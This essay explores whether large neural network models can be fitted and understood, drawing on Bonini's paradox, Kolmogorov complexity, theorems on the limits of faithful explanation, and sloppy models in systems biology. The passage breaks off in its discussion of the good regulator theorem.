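# Can large network models of complex systems be trained and understood?

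## Networks as models, and explanations as models of networks

A neural network is a mathematical model made of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number for its strength. The units originally represented neurons and the weights represented synapses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry still introduces them that way, but most network models today have little to do with brains. People fit them to any complex system that yields enough data, such as human language or the activity of a cell. A computer fits a network by adjusting the weights a little at a time until the network's output resembles the data. The largest networks have many billions of weights. As these models have grown, people have doubted whether the fitting still works at that size and whether the finished network is any easier to understand than the system it models.

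### A network small enough to write out

A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, can be built to output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Between the inputs and the output is a layer of two units, called "hidden" because its values are neither inputs nor outputs of the network. Each hidden unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, then adds up the products and its own constant, the bias. The unit passes on its activation, which is the sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. One working choice of weights and biases gives h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) for the hidden units, and y = h₁ − 2h₂ for the output.

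| x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network has nine adjustable numbers, or parameters, counting the biases and the weights that happen to equal 1. Without the cutoff at zero, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum of the inputs, and if each input alone raises such a sum from 0 to 1, both together raise it to 2.

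A person can pick the numbers by hand for a network this small. Training finds them from examples, using a loss that measures how far the output is from the right answer. Here the loss is the square of the difference. Suppose every number is already right except w, the weight from h₂ to the output, which starts at −1 instead of −2. For the input (1, 1), the network gives 2 + w = 1 where the right answer is 0, so the loss is 1. As a function of w, the loss is (2 + w)², and its slope at w = −1 is 2. Because the slope is positive, making w slightly smaller reduces the loss. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, by a fraction of the slope. With a fraction of 0.25, w goes from −1 to −1.5 and the loss drops to 0.25. Another step takes w to −1.75 and the loss to about 0.06. In a real network, the computer works out the slope for every parameter (the list of slopes is the gradient)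 and moves all the parameters at once, many thousands of times.

A language model is a network model of text. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the token that actually followed. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. The models behind today's chatbots are first trained this way, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Most of their arithmetic is multiplying and adding, as in the example above, but with many more layers.

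### Bonini's firm

Doubt about whether models of complex systems can be understood predates this work and comes from business studies. Around 1960 Charles Bonini, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, wrote a computer simulation of a hypothetical company, which he published in 1963. According to *The Role of Computer Simulation in Corporate Management* (Mazel, 1975), the simulation had submodels for manufacturing, industrial engineering, accounting and sales, and it drew on behavioural science as well as economics, letting Bonini make the people in the firm more or less sensitive to pressure.

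Each rule in Bonini's model of a firm was easy to understand. *Structural Problems in Organization Theory* (Fricks, 1967) describes the rule the executive committee used to make its quarterly plan. The program forecast the next quarter's profit and set a target equal to the average profit of several past quarters. The plan stood if the forecast reached the target. Otherwise, the program raised an "index of pressure", made the next adjustment on a fixed list, and recalculated. It first cut the cost standards of two manufacturing departments, then raised the sales forecasts for products whose sales had fallen, then lowered the prices of the two products with the highest expected margins, and only then lowered the target. A reader can work through these steps by hand. Fricks chose to study Bonini's firm partly because the relations among its parts were easy to establish.

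Bonini had written every one of those rules, but he admitted on page 136 of his text, "We cannot explain completely the reasons why the firm behaves in a specific fashion" (quoted in Starbuck, 2004, *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World*). He said the model was too complex for anyone to trace behaviour through it and pinpoint a causal mechanism. William Starbuck, a fellow student who had attempted a similar simulation and given up, later named this difficulty after him. A log of every calculation would not have helped much because, as Starbuck points out, simulations run through so many tiny steps that the log becomes a data-analysis problem of its own.

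The general statement dates from 1971. Dutton and Starbuck (1971), in *Computer Simulation Models of Human Behavior*, had classified 2,034 simulation studies, so they had seen a good deal of the genre. In an anthology of the same year they wrote that a model of a complex system becomes less understandable as it becomes more complete. There is also a stronger wording, which Starbuck still used in 2004: a model that grows more realistic becomes just as difficult to understand as the process it represents. The weaker claim is about a direction, while the stronger one is about where the road ends. (The mathematician John von Neumann had already gone further in the 1940s, with the suggestion that for some systems no description is simpler than the system itself.)

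Bonini's own case supports the weaker claim much better than the stronger one. The company he modeled did not exist, so the model was hard to understand because it had many interacting rules, not because it closely matched a real firm. In one respect the program was far easier to study than a company, since Bonini could simulate many years of business in a short time, change a rule, and run them again. Starbuck (1993) granted something similar in *Watch Where You Step!*, writing that complex simulations are very hard to understand but that even the very complex ones are much simpler than people.

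### Why anyone would want a partial model

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener discussed the idea of a complete model in 1945. In *Opening a Closed Box*, Shalizi describes their paper, "The Role of Models in Science", as among the first self-conscious accounts of how and why scientists use models. Its best-known line, on page 320 according to Today in Science History's *Arturo Rosenblueth Quotes*, is that the best material model of a cat is another cat, and preferably the same one. "Material" here means a physical stand-in, as opposed to a set of equations. Researchers can experiment on a second cat, but merely having one doesn't help them understand how cats work.

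Rosenblueth and Wiener argued that science has to work with partial models. In passages quoted in *Philosophy of Modeling* (Podnieks, 2018), they said that no substantial part of the universe is simple enough to grasp whole, so scientists replace it with something of similar but simpler structure. They did not regard this as defeat, since the main tool of science is the human mind, which is finite. If they are right, Bonini's paradox is less a paradox than a reminder that scientists simplify systems so that people can understand them.

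Dutton and Starbuck had some direct experience of this. For six years, on and off, they tried to simulate Charlie, a production scheduler in a factory. One winter they ran 577 experiments on a single estimating task that he did many times a day. Starbuck recalls that the experiments taught them how Charlie thought, and also why an exact simulation of his behaviour was less informative than an abstract model. This evidence comes from one man and one task, recalled two decades later, but the same people had tried for both an exact and a simple model of the same thing and preferred the simple one.

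### Fitting, predicting and understanding

The paradox concerns understanding. People arguing about large models often confuse this with whether anyone can fit the model to its data and whether it then predicts well. A model can do well on one of these three and badly on another.

To fit the training data, a network must have some parameter setting that gives a low loss, and training must find it. The nine-parameter network has a setting that fits perfectly, but gradient descent never finds it if both hidden units start out stuck at zero for every input. Small changes to their weights then don't change the loss, so the slopes for those weights are zero. Networks with many layers have a milder form of this problem, called vanishing gradients, which made them hard to train for a long time. Bonini never faced this kind of fitting problem because he wrote his rules himself.

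A model predicts well if its error stays low on cases that weren't used to fit it. A table that stores every training example has no training loss but is useless for a new case. This is why Jeremy Gunawardena, a mathematician who works on biological models, advises modellers to try to prove a model wrong once they have fitted it. BioMed Central reports this advice from his review of the subject.

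Understanding can be missing even when a network's fit and predictions are both excellent. Green, in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, imagines a historian who trains a network with 72 hidden units on past uprisings. The inputs encode conditions such as the state of the economy, the morale of the population and the political ideas in fashion, and the outputs encode whether the result was revolution, concessions or suppression. Even if the simulation works very well, the historian has surely not learned that revolutions involve 72 of anything, since some other number of hidden units might have worked just as well.

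Green, a psychologist, contrasts this with models that consist of explicit rules. One computer model of grammar contains a rule for attaching nouns because without it, nouns would not attach to noun phrases and the sentences would come out wrong. But there is probably "no reason in particular" why a network contains unit 123. So a trained network is in one way harder to understand than Bonini's model of a firm. Bonini could understand his model's parts, though not the whole, but a network's parts do not come with an interpretation.

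Green's conclusion that the historian has learned very little seems a bit harsh. If the network is also right about uprisings that were not in its training data, the historian learns that those economic and political variables carry enough information to predict the outcome, which he may not have known before. He still has no account of how they lead to it. Green does accept that a simulation adds to knowledge once someone can interpret its internal activity, but at the time Green saw no convincing way to do that, short of treating the units as literal neurons. Research in mechanistic interpretability now attempts it by working out the computations inside trained networks.

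How much it matters to understand a model depends on who is using it and for what. A forecaster who only needs the number may not care how the model produces it. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski, in *Computing the Perfect Model*, argue that economists seldom practise true simulation because it does not fit their discipline's idea of understanding. Starbuck cites an observation from 1981 that policy-makers believe a simulation only if it has few equations and a transparent relation between inputs and outputs.

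### The same worry, twice

An explanation of a trained network is also a model. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky wrote in 1965, in a definition Podnieks reprints, that for a given observer, one object is a model of another to the extent that the observer can use it to answer questions of interest about the other. Networks and explanations both fit this definition, because people use a network to answer questions about the world and an explanation to answer questions about the network. Bonini had already faced the task of explaining a model. To learn what his simulation did, he picked eight factors with two settings each, ran 64 of the 256 possible combinations for 108 simulated periods apiece, and averaged the results. Mazel had doubts about the statistics, but Bonini studied his large simulation as a scientist would study an unfamiliar object, and he produced a small model of it.

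The obvious explanation of the nine-parameter network is that it outputs 1 when its inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. This is much shorter than the list of parameters, and it is faithful on the four inputs in the table, meaning that it matches what the network does. When both inputs are 0.5, the explanation predicts 0, but h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the network outputs 1. A better explanation is that the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, rising from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0 as the sum goes from 1 to 2. This holds for every pair of inputs between 0 and 1, but it takes longer to state and is less like anything a person would have wanted the network to do. Bonini's paradox may apply to explanations too. If a faithful model of a complex system is hard to understand, perhaps a faithful explanation of a complex network is as well.

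How accurately an explanation describes a network is separate from how accurately the network describes the world. A rule from a grammar book may describe English correctly but explain a language model poorly, because the model produces the same sentences in some other way. A researcher may also explain exactly how a network reaches a wrong answer.

The second level, explaining the network, has one large advantage over the first, which is that its target can be fully observed. Podnieks distinguishes simplifying such a target from inventing structures behind one that is partly hidden, as physicists did when they proposed atoms. People who study a brain or an economy have to invent a lot of structure, whereas someone with a copy of a trained network can read every parameter, record every activation, change any of them and run the network again.

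Full access does not prevent bad explanations, however. In 1966 Starbuck was analyzing data from an experiment on teams playing a business game. The correlations looked nothing like what he had expected, so he spent a couple of weeks working out why the variables were related as they were, and arrived at a complete and logical theory. Then he went back through the calculations and found that his assistant had left out two minus signs, so the theory that had satisfied him explained an error. An explanation of a network can likewise be checked against the network itself, by using the explanation to predict what the network will do on new inputs or after a change to its parts, and then running the network to see if the prediction is right.

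## The argument that a faithful description is as long as the system

Von Neumann made his suggestion about systems with no simpler description in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena on 20 September 1948. He came to it through a theorem by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts about networks of idealized neurons, each of which fires when it receives enough excitatory signals and no inhibitory signal. They proved that such networks can carry out any behaviour that a person can define completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann thought this refuted the claim that no mechanism could do what the nervous system does, because anyone who could state exactly what the nervous system does would already have specified a network that does it.

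Von Neumann used the recognition of triangles to show how much someone might have to write to describe an ability in words. It is easy to describe how an organism might classify figures with three straight sides. But people also recognize triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their sides, or with only a shaded interior, and each addition makes the description longer. Recognizing triangles is a small part of recognizing similar shapes, which is a tiny part of what von Neumann called visual analogy, the general ability to see one thing as like another. He saw no basis for guessing whether a full account would fill thousands of volumes, millions, or some quite impractical number. He said the simplest way to define visual analogy might be to describe how the visual brain is connected.

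Von Neumann said it was "not at all certain" that a real object could not be its own simplest description. He mentioned that some results in modern logic pointed that way, but he offered no proof. He still wanted a new logical theory of complicated automata, and he expected logic to become like neurology more than neurology would become like logic. He put the number of neurons in the central nervous system at about ten billion, so a wiring diagram might be the shortest description available and still be too long to be useful to a reader.

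### Measuring the length of a description

Making this argument mathematical requires a definition of the length of a description. Ray Solomonoff in 1964, Andrey Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966 each proposed one independently, according to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs the string and then stops. Repeating "01" a million times makes a string of two million bits, but a very short program can print it, so its complexity is low. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter put in front of it, and the interpreter has the same length whatever the string.

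Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, as counting shows. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Programs are also strings of bits, so the number of programs shorter than n − c bits is 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁻¹, or 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1. Each program outputs at most one string, so at least 2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ + 1 of the strings have no program shorter than n − c bits. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* gives the same result in fractions: for at least half of all strings of a given length, no program saves more than one bit, and for at least three-quarters, no program saves more than two. With c = 10, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

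The argument carries over to functions. A function that gives a yes/no answer for 20 binary inputs has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible input combinations, so a table of all its answers takes 1,048,576 bits. Every string of that length is the table of some function, and picking a function at random is the same as picking a string at random. The chance that some program more than 20 bits shorter than the table can reproduce it is less than one in a million.

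Now take parity, which is "yes" when an odd number of the 20 inputs are 1. Its table is just as long, but one line describes it: add up the inputs and check whether the total is odd. (The nine-parameter network computes parity for two inputs.)

The counting argument proves that almost all possible systems are incompressible, like the random function, but it doesn't prove that the systems people want to model, such as language, the brain or a firm, are among them. Seeing half the table of a random function doesn't help a researcher predict the other half, so no amount of training would produce a network that does well on new cases. A network that does predict well on new cases has picked up some regularity, and a regularity shortens the description.

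Nobody can settle the matter by calculation either, because no program computes Kolmogorov complexity for every string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) recounts Chaitin's proof that any given system of axioms has a limit, L, on the complexity it can prove. No proof in the system shows that a particular string has a complexity above L, although nearly all long strings do. If such proofs existed for a large L, a short program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one it found, and print the string. That program would itself be a description of the string shorter than L, which contradicts the proof. According to Finzi and colleagues, the limit on typical machines is often no more than a few thousand bits. So even if some trained network has no description shorter than a gigabyte, nobody can prove it.

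### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Without a proof for particular systems, people have to argue from examples. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a Go position, and people have long tried to distil the game into instructional books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to a heavy tail in the rules of good Go, meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information about how to play better.

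Their other example is balloons. An adult has learned that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. People recognize roughly 30,000 categories of object, know a good deal about each, and have also learned more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A model that matches human performance needs all of this knowledge, and Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of it comes from a world that cannot be compressed. They also point out that researchers who try to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cannot readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and that the shrunken networks are still not readable in any meaningful sense.

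The balloons seem to me a better example of Kolmogorov complexity than Go, because perfect play at Go has a short description. The rules are simple, and a short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every continuation to the end of the game. It would never finish, since Lillicrap and Kording put the number of possible games above 10 to the power 10⁴⁸. They have shown that nobody knows a description of perfect play that is both short and quick to use, which is a different claim and perhaps matters more to a person who wants to understand the game. Facts about balloons don't follow from any short set of rules, unless one counts a simulation of the history of the world, so somebody has to put them into the program.

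The figure of 100,000 parameters is weaker evidence. It reflects what engineers had achieved by 2019 with the methods they had, and Chaitin's theorem implies that nobody could prove that a much shorter version does not exist.

### Explanations without error

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model and its explanation as functions from inputs to outputs, and measures the complexity of each by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao proves that the simplest explanation with no error is exactly as complex as the model. Any explanation simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant must differ from it on at least one input.

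To prove this by contradiction, suppose g is simpler than f but agrees with it on every input. Then g and f are the same function, so the shortest program for g also computes f. This means f is no more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is correct, but it comes close to restating the definition, and all the difficulty now lies in finding the complexity of f, which nobody can compute. It has the merit of applying to models of the world as well as to explanations of networks. If f is the behaviour of a brain or an economy, the theorem becomes a version of Starbuck's stronger wording of Bonini's paradox, with "long" in place of "difficult to understand".

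That substitution leaves out the interaction of simple rules, which was the source of Bonini's difficulty and can make a system hard to understand even when its description is short. Kolmogorov complexity sets a minimum for how much there is to read, but understanding the system may take much more than reading its description.

### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

Rao's theorem relates an explanation to a model but leaves out how good the model is. A language model, moreover, gives probabilities instead of a single fixed answer. In May 2026 Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved an inequality that covers both. For an input x, an output y and a completely faithful explanation e of what the network does on x, with lengths in bits,

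−log₂ Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

- Q(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to output y on input x. The first term is therefore the loss: zero if the network gives y probability 1, one bit if it gives y probability one-half, and about ten bits for a probability of one in a thousand.
- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the largest number of bits that any character takes, which is 7 for plain English text. L|e| is then the length of the explanation in bits, or slightly more.
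- The term with the 2 in front is small. For an explanation of a million bits it is about 40 bits.
- C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it has x to work from. This is the conditional form of Kolmogorov complexity.
- c is a constant that depends on the choice of programming language and the like, but not on the network, the input or the output.

For Suzuki and Wang, an explanation e is "completely faithful" if an interpreter program, fixed in advance, can calculate from e the probability of every possible output to any precision. Without this requirement, someone could number every network and offer "network 17" as an explanation.

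To prove the inequality, Suzuki and Wang build a program that outputs y. It uses Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, a method that turns probabilities into code words. For example, a network might give three outputs the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The method lays these end to end on the line from 0 to 1, so the first output occupies 0 to 0.5, the second 0.5 to 0.75 and the third 0.75 to 1. In binary, every number in the first stretch begins 0.0, in the second 0.10 and in the third 0.11, so the digits 0, 10 or 11 after the point are enough to identify the output. An output with probability Q occupies a stretch of width Q, and identifying it takes about −log₂ Q binary digits, plus a few for rounding.

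The program consists of a decoder, the explanation e and the code word for y. Given x, it computes the probabilities from the explanation, lays out the stretches, and uses the code word to find y. The extra logarithm in the inequality accounts for marking where the explanation ends and the code word begins. Since the program produces y from x, its length is at least C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that does so, and this gives the inequality.

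Averaged over the inputs and outputs that the network meets in use, the inequality rules out a combination of four conditions:

1. The right outputs are complex, even for someone who has the inputs.
2. The network performs well, so its average loss is low.
3. There is a completely faithful explanation for every input.
4. The explanations are short.

People really care that the explanation is interpretable, but interpretability is hard to define. Suzuki and Wang use shortness instead, because nobody can interpret an explanation too long to read. A person reading English at a normal speed, day and night, takes in about 4 billion bits a year. A network with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 16 billion bits in a common format. Its parameter file is a completely faithful explanation, but would take four years to read. Suzuki and Wang reason that people will not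 give up hard tasks, good performance or readable explanations, so in most applications they will have to give up complete faithfulness.

### Coin flips and yes/no answers

The result depends heavily on what "well" means in the second condition. Suppose the task is to output n flips of a fair coin. All sequences are equally likely, so the best possible network gives each one a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, and its loss is n bits. By the counting argument, a typical sequence has a complexity of about n. The inequality then requires only that n plus the length of the explanation be at least about n, which is true for an explanation of any length. The explanation "every sequence is equally likely" is complete and easy to read, even though the outputs are as complex as possible and no network could do better at the task. This is not formally a counterexample, because the theorem measures performance against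 zero loss rather than the lowest achievable loss, so a loss of n bits does not count as low.

Suzuki and Wang note in an appendix that their inequality would imply nothing about the length of explanations if they replaced the complexity term with entropy, the average loss of a perfect predictor. They also give the opposite case, a task where the right output is always the same incompressible string. A perfect network then has no loss, but a faithful explanation has to be about as long as the string.

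Language lies somewhere between the two. Many different sentences can reasonably follow a given one, so even the best language model has a loss well above zero. The inequality therefore matters for explaining the model only to the extent that the complexity of the text exceeds this unavoidable loss, and nobody knows how large that excess is.

Short outputs cause a different problem. A program can always print y directly, so C(y|x) is never more than a constant above the length of y. When the output is a single yes or no, the right-hand side of the inequality is about one bit, apart from constants, even for the random function of 20 inputs, which is the least compressible example in this section. Even if a network reproduced all 1,048,576 of that function's answers perfectly, the explanation "on this input, yes" would satisfy the inequality.

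This is because e only has to explain the network's behaviour on one input. Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation for all inputs must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single input, but this adds little if each single-input explanation needs only one bit. For a chatbot, the bound for one prompt is at most about the length of the reply, which the user can presumably read.

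This can be fixed without changing the theorem, because Suzuki and Wang's definition of an AI system allows any string as an input. A long batch of questions can therefore count as one input, and the list of answers as one output. Let x be the list of all 1,048,576 combinations and y the list of answers. For the random function, C(y|x) is about 1,048,576 bits. A perfect network has no loss, so its explanation also needs about that many bits, or some 150,000 characters of plain text. For parity, C(y|x) is tiny, and the bound is negligible compared with the constants.

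In this form the inequality recovers Rao's result and adds a trade-off between explanation and performance. A network that answers every question with fifty-fifty odds has a one-line explanation and a loss of 1,048,576 bits. One that stores half the table and guesses the rest needs an explanation of about 524,288 bits and has a loss of about 524,288 bits. The sum of explanation length and loss never falls much below 1,048,576 bits. Using batches also handles the coin flips, because the unavoidable loss grows along with the complexity of the outputs. Subtracting that loss leaves the complexity of the rule behind the outputs, which is close to zero for fair coins.

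Suzuki and Wang also mention extending the output to include the network's internal activations. The output is then long even for a single question, so the one-bit limit no longer applies. But a completely faithful explanation would have to reproduce every activation exactly, and few people want that from an explanation.

### Large networks with short descriptions

The number of parameters in a network gives only an upper limit on its complexity, so a network with a billion parameters may have a description much shorter than a billion numbers. Anyone who has the training code, the data and the random seed, a number that determines all the supposedly random choices, can run the training again and get the same parameters, provided that the computer repeats the arithmetic exactly. The network is therefore no more complex than those three things together, give or take a constant. For example,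 a short program can generate examples of parity, train a million-parameter network on them and print all the parameters.

AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, is a less artificial example. Finzi and colleagues point out that it used no human games. The rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, and deterministic calculation cannot meaningfully increase Kolmogorov complexity, so the weights of this large, superhuman network have low Kolmogorov complexity.

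Finzi and colleagues regard this as a defect of the measure, since AlphaZero has obviously learned something. Kolmogorov complexity ignores computing time, so a program that takes years to print its answer counts the same as one of equal length that takes a second. They propose a measure called epiplexity that accounts for computing time. Among programs that run within a time limit, one minimizes the sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of that program is the epiplexity of the data. Truly random data has almost no epiplexity, because the best program for it is a short one that treats every outcome as equally likely.

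A good pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from noise without the key. Suppose somebody fills the table of the 20-input function this way. The generator and the key together are then a complete and faithful description of the function, and they are far shorter than the table. But to anyone who has only the table, the function looks just like the random one. So a short explanation may exist without anyone having a practical way to find it.

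For real networks, Finzi and colleagues warn that counting the bits in the parameter file can greatly overestimate the information in it, particularly when a large model has trained on relatively little data. In one of their estimates, two computers start with the same untrained network. The first sends the training data to the second in pieces, encoding each piece with the network's current probabilities, and both computers then train on that piece. At the end both hold the same trained network. Early pieces take many bits because the network still predicts badly, and later ones take fewer. The number of bits beyond what the pieces would have taken at the final level of loss is a rough measure of the information that has gone into the parameters. For typical datasets, the structure that Finzi and colleagues measure is orders of magnitude smaller than the random part of the data.

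None of this proves that large language models have short descriptions. Their training text usually takes up more bits than their parameters, so describing a model by its training code, seed and data gives no useful upper limit on description length. Suzuki and Wang write that if a short program could do the task, the complexity of the right outputs would be low and their theorem would not be an obstacle. They hypothesize that no such program exists for language, because programs did not write text well until large language models arrived. That seems plausible and agrees with the argument about balloons, but a short program could exist without anyone having found it.

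Even a short recipe would not be what most people mean by an explanation. Code, seed and rules together describe AlphaZero's network completely, but someone who read all three would still not know why it prefers one move to another. Lillicrap and Kording similarly observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize images, yet nobody can state how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Suzuki and Wang's argument requires long explanations to be uninterpretable, but it doesn't require short ones to be interpretable, so someone could satisfy their formal conditions without explaining anything.

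### Parity with a thousand exceptions

If we return to parity on 20 inputs and reverse the answer for 1,000 combinations chosen at random, a completely faithful description has to identify those exceptions, which takes about 11,500 bits, or more than 1,600 characters of plain text. The old one-line description, "check whether the total is odd", is wrong on fewer than one combination in a thousand. Rao's theorem and the batch form of Suzuki and Wang's inequality both apply in full to this function, so no description as short as that line is free of error. Someone who reads only that line still learns nearly everything about the function, unless the 1,000 exceptions are the cases that matter.

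Neither theorem distinguishes this function from one for which every short description is badly wrong. Rao's zero-error theorem guarantees that a short description is wrong on at least one input, but it doesn't indicate how many. Rao also argues that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. The zero-error theorem alone does not support that claim, because the parity example has a one-line explanation with negligible error. Suzuki and Wang's proof assumes an explanation from which the interpreter can recover every probability to any precision, and they leave partly faithful explanations to future work. They advise researchers to explain the parts of a network's behaviour that matter for its use, and regulators to assume that every explanation is incomplete. People have to measure the error in an explanation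 case by case.

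## When a shorter model is good enough

The air in an office contains about 10²⁵ molecules. According to *Prediction* (2010), each one follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. An engineer can still calculate the pressure on the walls very accurately from the volume of the room, the number of molecules and the temperature. Pressure is the combined push of all the molecules hitting the wall, and temperature measures their average energy of motion. Replacing many detailed variables with a few summary variables is called coarse-graining.

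Lillicrap and Kording point to the properties of a gas that make a shorter model work. All its atoms are the same, so it makes no difference which of them hits the wall. A few collisions also wipe out nearly all trace of where an atom came from. The number of atoms helps too, because random variation in an average of N independent contributions shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. For 10²⁵ atoms, that is less than one part in a trillion.

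A shorter model can sometimes leave out even the details of how the parts move. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) discusses particles that hop at random. Suppose particle A hops one place left or right at every step, with equal probability. Particle B stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise hops two places, with either direction equally likely. After one step they are easy to tell apart, because A is never at its starting point and B usually is. After 100 steps, each has about an 8% chance of being back where it started, and their chances of being at other positions are nearly the same too. This is because the two kinds of hop have the same average (zero) and the same average square (one), and hardly anything else about them matters after many steps.

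Predicting the first step, however, requires the full description. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) makes the same point about the Ising model, a standard model of magnets, which has a simple summary only for questions about long distances and times. So whether a shorter model is good enough depends on the questions as well as the system.

### Sloppy models

Fitted models often have a shorter model hidden inside them. Take two radioactive substances, mixed in equal amounts, with a detector that measures only the total. If they decay at rates a and b, the total at time t is e⁻ᵃᵗ + e⁻ᵇᵗ. Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2009), in *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?*, use this model with measurements at times 1/3, 1 and 3. Suppose the true rates are 1.0 and 1.2:

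| a and b | t = 1/3 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.2 (true) | 1.387 | 0.669 | 0.077 |
| 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.386 | 0.666 | 0.074 |
| 0.9 and 1.3 | 1.389 | 0.679 | 0.087 |
| 1.1 and 1.3 | 1.341 | 0.605 | 0.057 |

Each of the lower three rows changes both rates by 0.1. With a typical measurement error of 0.02, the detector can tell the last row from the truth but not the other two. Raising one rate and lowering the other leaves the total almost unchanged.

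The Fisher information matrix measures this. It is a table with one row and one column for each parameter. To fill it in, work out how much each prediction changes per unit change in each parameter. A small increase in a lowers the three totals at rates of 0.239, 0.368 and 0.149, and a small increase in b lowers them at rates of 0.223, 0.301 and 0.082. For each pair of parameters, multiply the matching numbers and add up the products. The entry for a with itself is 0.239² + 0.368² + 0.149² = 0.215, the entry for b with itself is 0.147, and the entry for a with b is 0.176. (The full definition also divides by the square of the measurement error.)

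Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameter changes, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the predictions respond to that combination. Here, the first eigenvector raises both rates and has an eigenvalue of 0.361. The second raises one rate and lowers the other, and its eigenvalue is 0.0014, about 250 times smaller. The uncertainty of the fit for each combination is the measurement error divided by the square root of the eigenvalue. This is about 0.03 for the first combination, which is close to an average of the two rates, and about 0.5 for the second, which is close to their difference. Researchers call well-determined combinations stiff and poorly determined ones sloppy.

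With more parameters, the eigenvalues spread out much further. Transtrum and colleagues explained this in 2009 by treating a fit as interpolation between data points. They considered a sum of any number of decaying exponentials with positive weights. If the sum is 1 at time 0 and 0.368 at time 1, it must lie between 0.37 and 0.78 at time 1/4, however many parameters it has. If a measurement at time 1/2 then gives 0.487, the midpoint of the range still possible there, the value at time 1/4 must lie between 0.56 and 0.65. For smooth models like this, each new data point narrows the range of values still possible by a roughly constant factor. As a result, the eigenvalues are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and in one of their examples eight eigenvalues spanned eight orders of magnitude. Most combinations of parameters can then change a lot without noticeably changing any prediction.

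Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues tested 17 published models in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007). The models described processes such as the cell cycle and circadian rhythm, and had between about ten and more than two hundred parameters. All 17 were sloppy, and in all but one the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. One model described growth signals in rat cells, and an earlier team had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points. The fit left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50, yet it gave tight predictions of how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of those predictions.

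Most combinations of the 48 parameters hardly matter, but this doesn't mean that most of the individual parameters are unimportant, because a combination usually involves many parameters at once. One of the predictions involved 24 parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that a modeller who measured each parameter separately would have to get all 24 to within about 25% to match the precision of the fit. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 could make the prediction useless, even if the modeller measured the other 23 to within 25%.

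For this reason, deleting parameters is not enough to shorten the model. Transtrum and colleagues describe a method in their 2015 review in which the modeller finds the combination of parameters that affects the predictions least and pushes it until the model reaches a limit with one parameter fewer. The modeller then refits the shorter model to the behaviour of the original and repeats the process. In the radioactive example, one such limit is a = b, which leaves a single rate of about 1.1. The method reduced the cell model from 48 parameters to 12 and from 29 differential equations to 6, and the shorter model fits the same data and makes the same predictions. One of its 12 parameters is a formula made from seven of the original ones, so a biologist can still trace it back to the reactions.

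The short model is only safe for questions that depend on the same stiff parameter combinations as the data. If a chemist separated the two radioactive substances and measured the slower-decaying one alone at time 3, the single-rate model would predict 0.037, about a quarter below the true value of 0.050, even though it matched every measurement of the total.

### The good regulator theorem

One well-known theorem seems to imply the opposite, that a controller has to copy whatever it controls. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a system in state s, a regulator that takes an action r, and an outcome z that depends on both. They called a regulator optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator is a function, r = h(s), that assigns one action to each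 state of the system.

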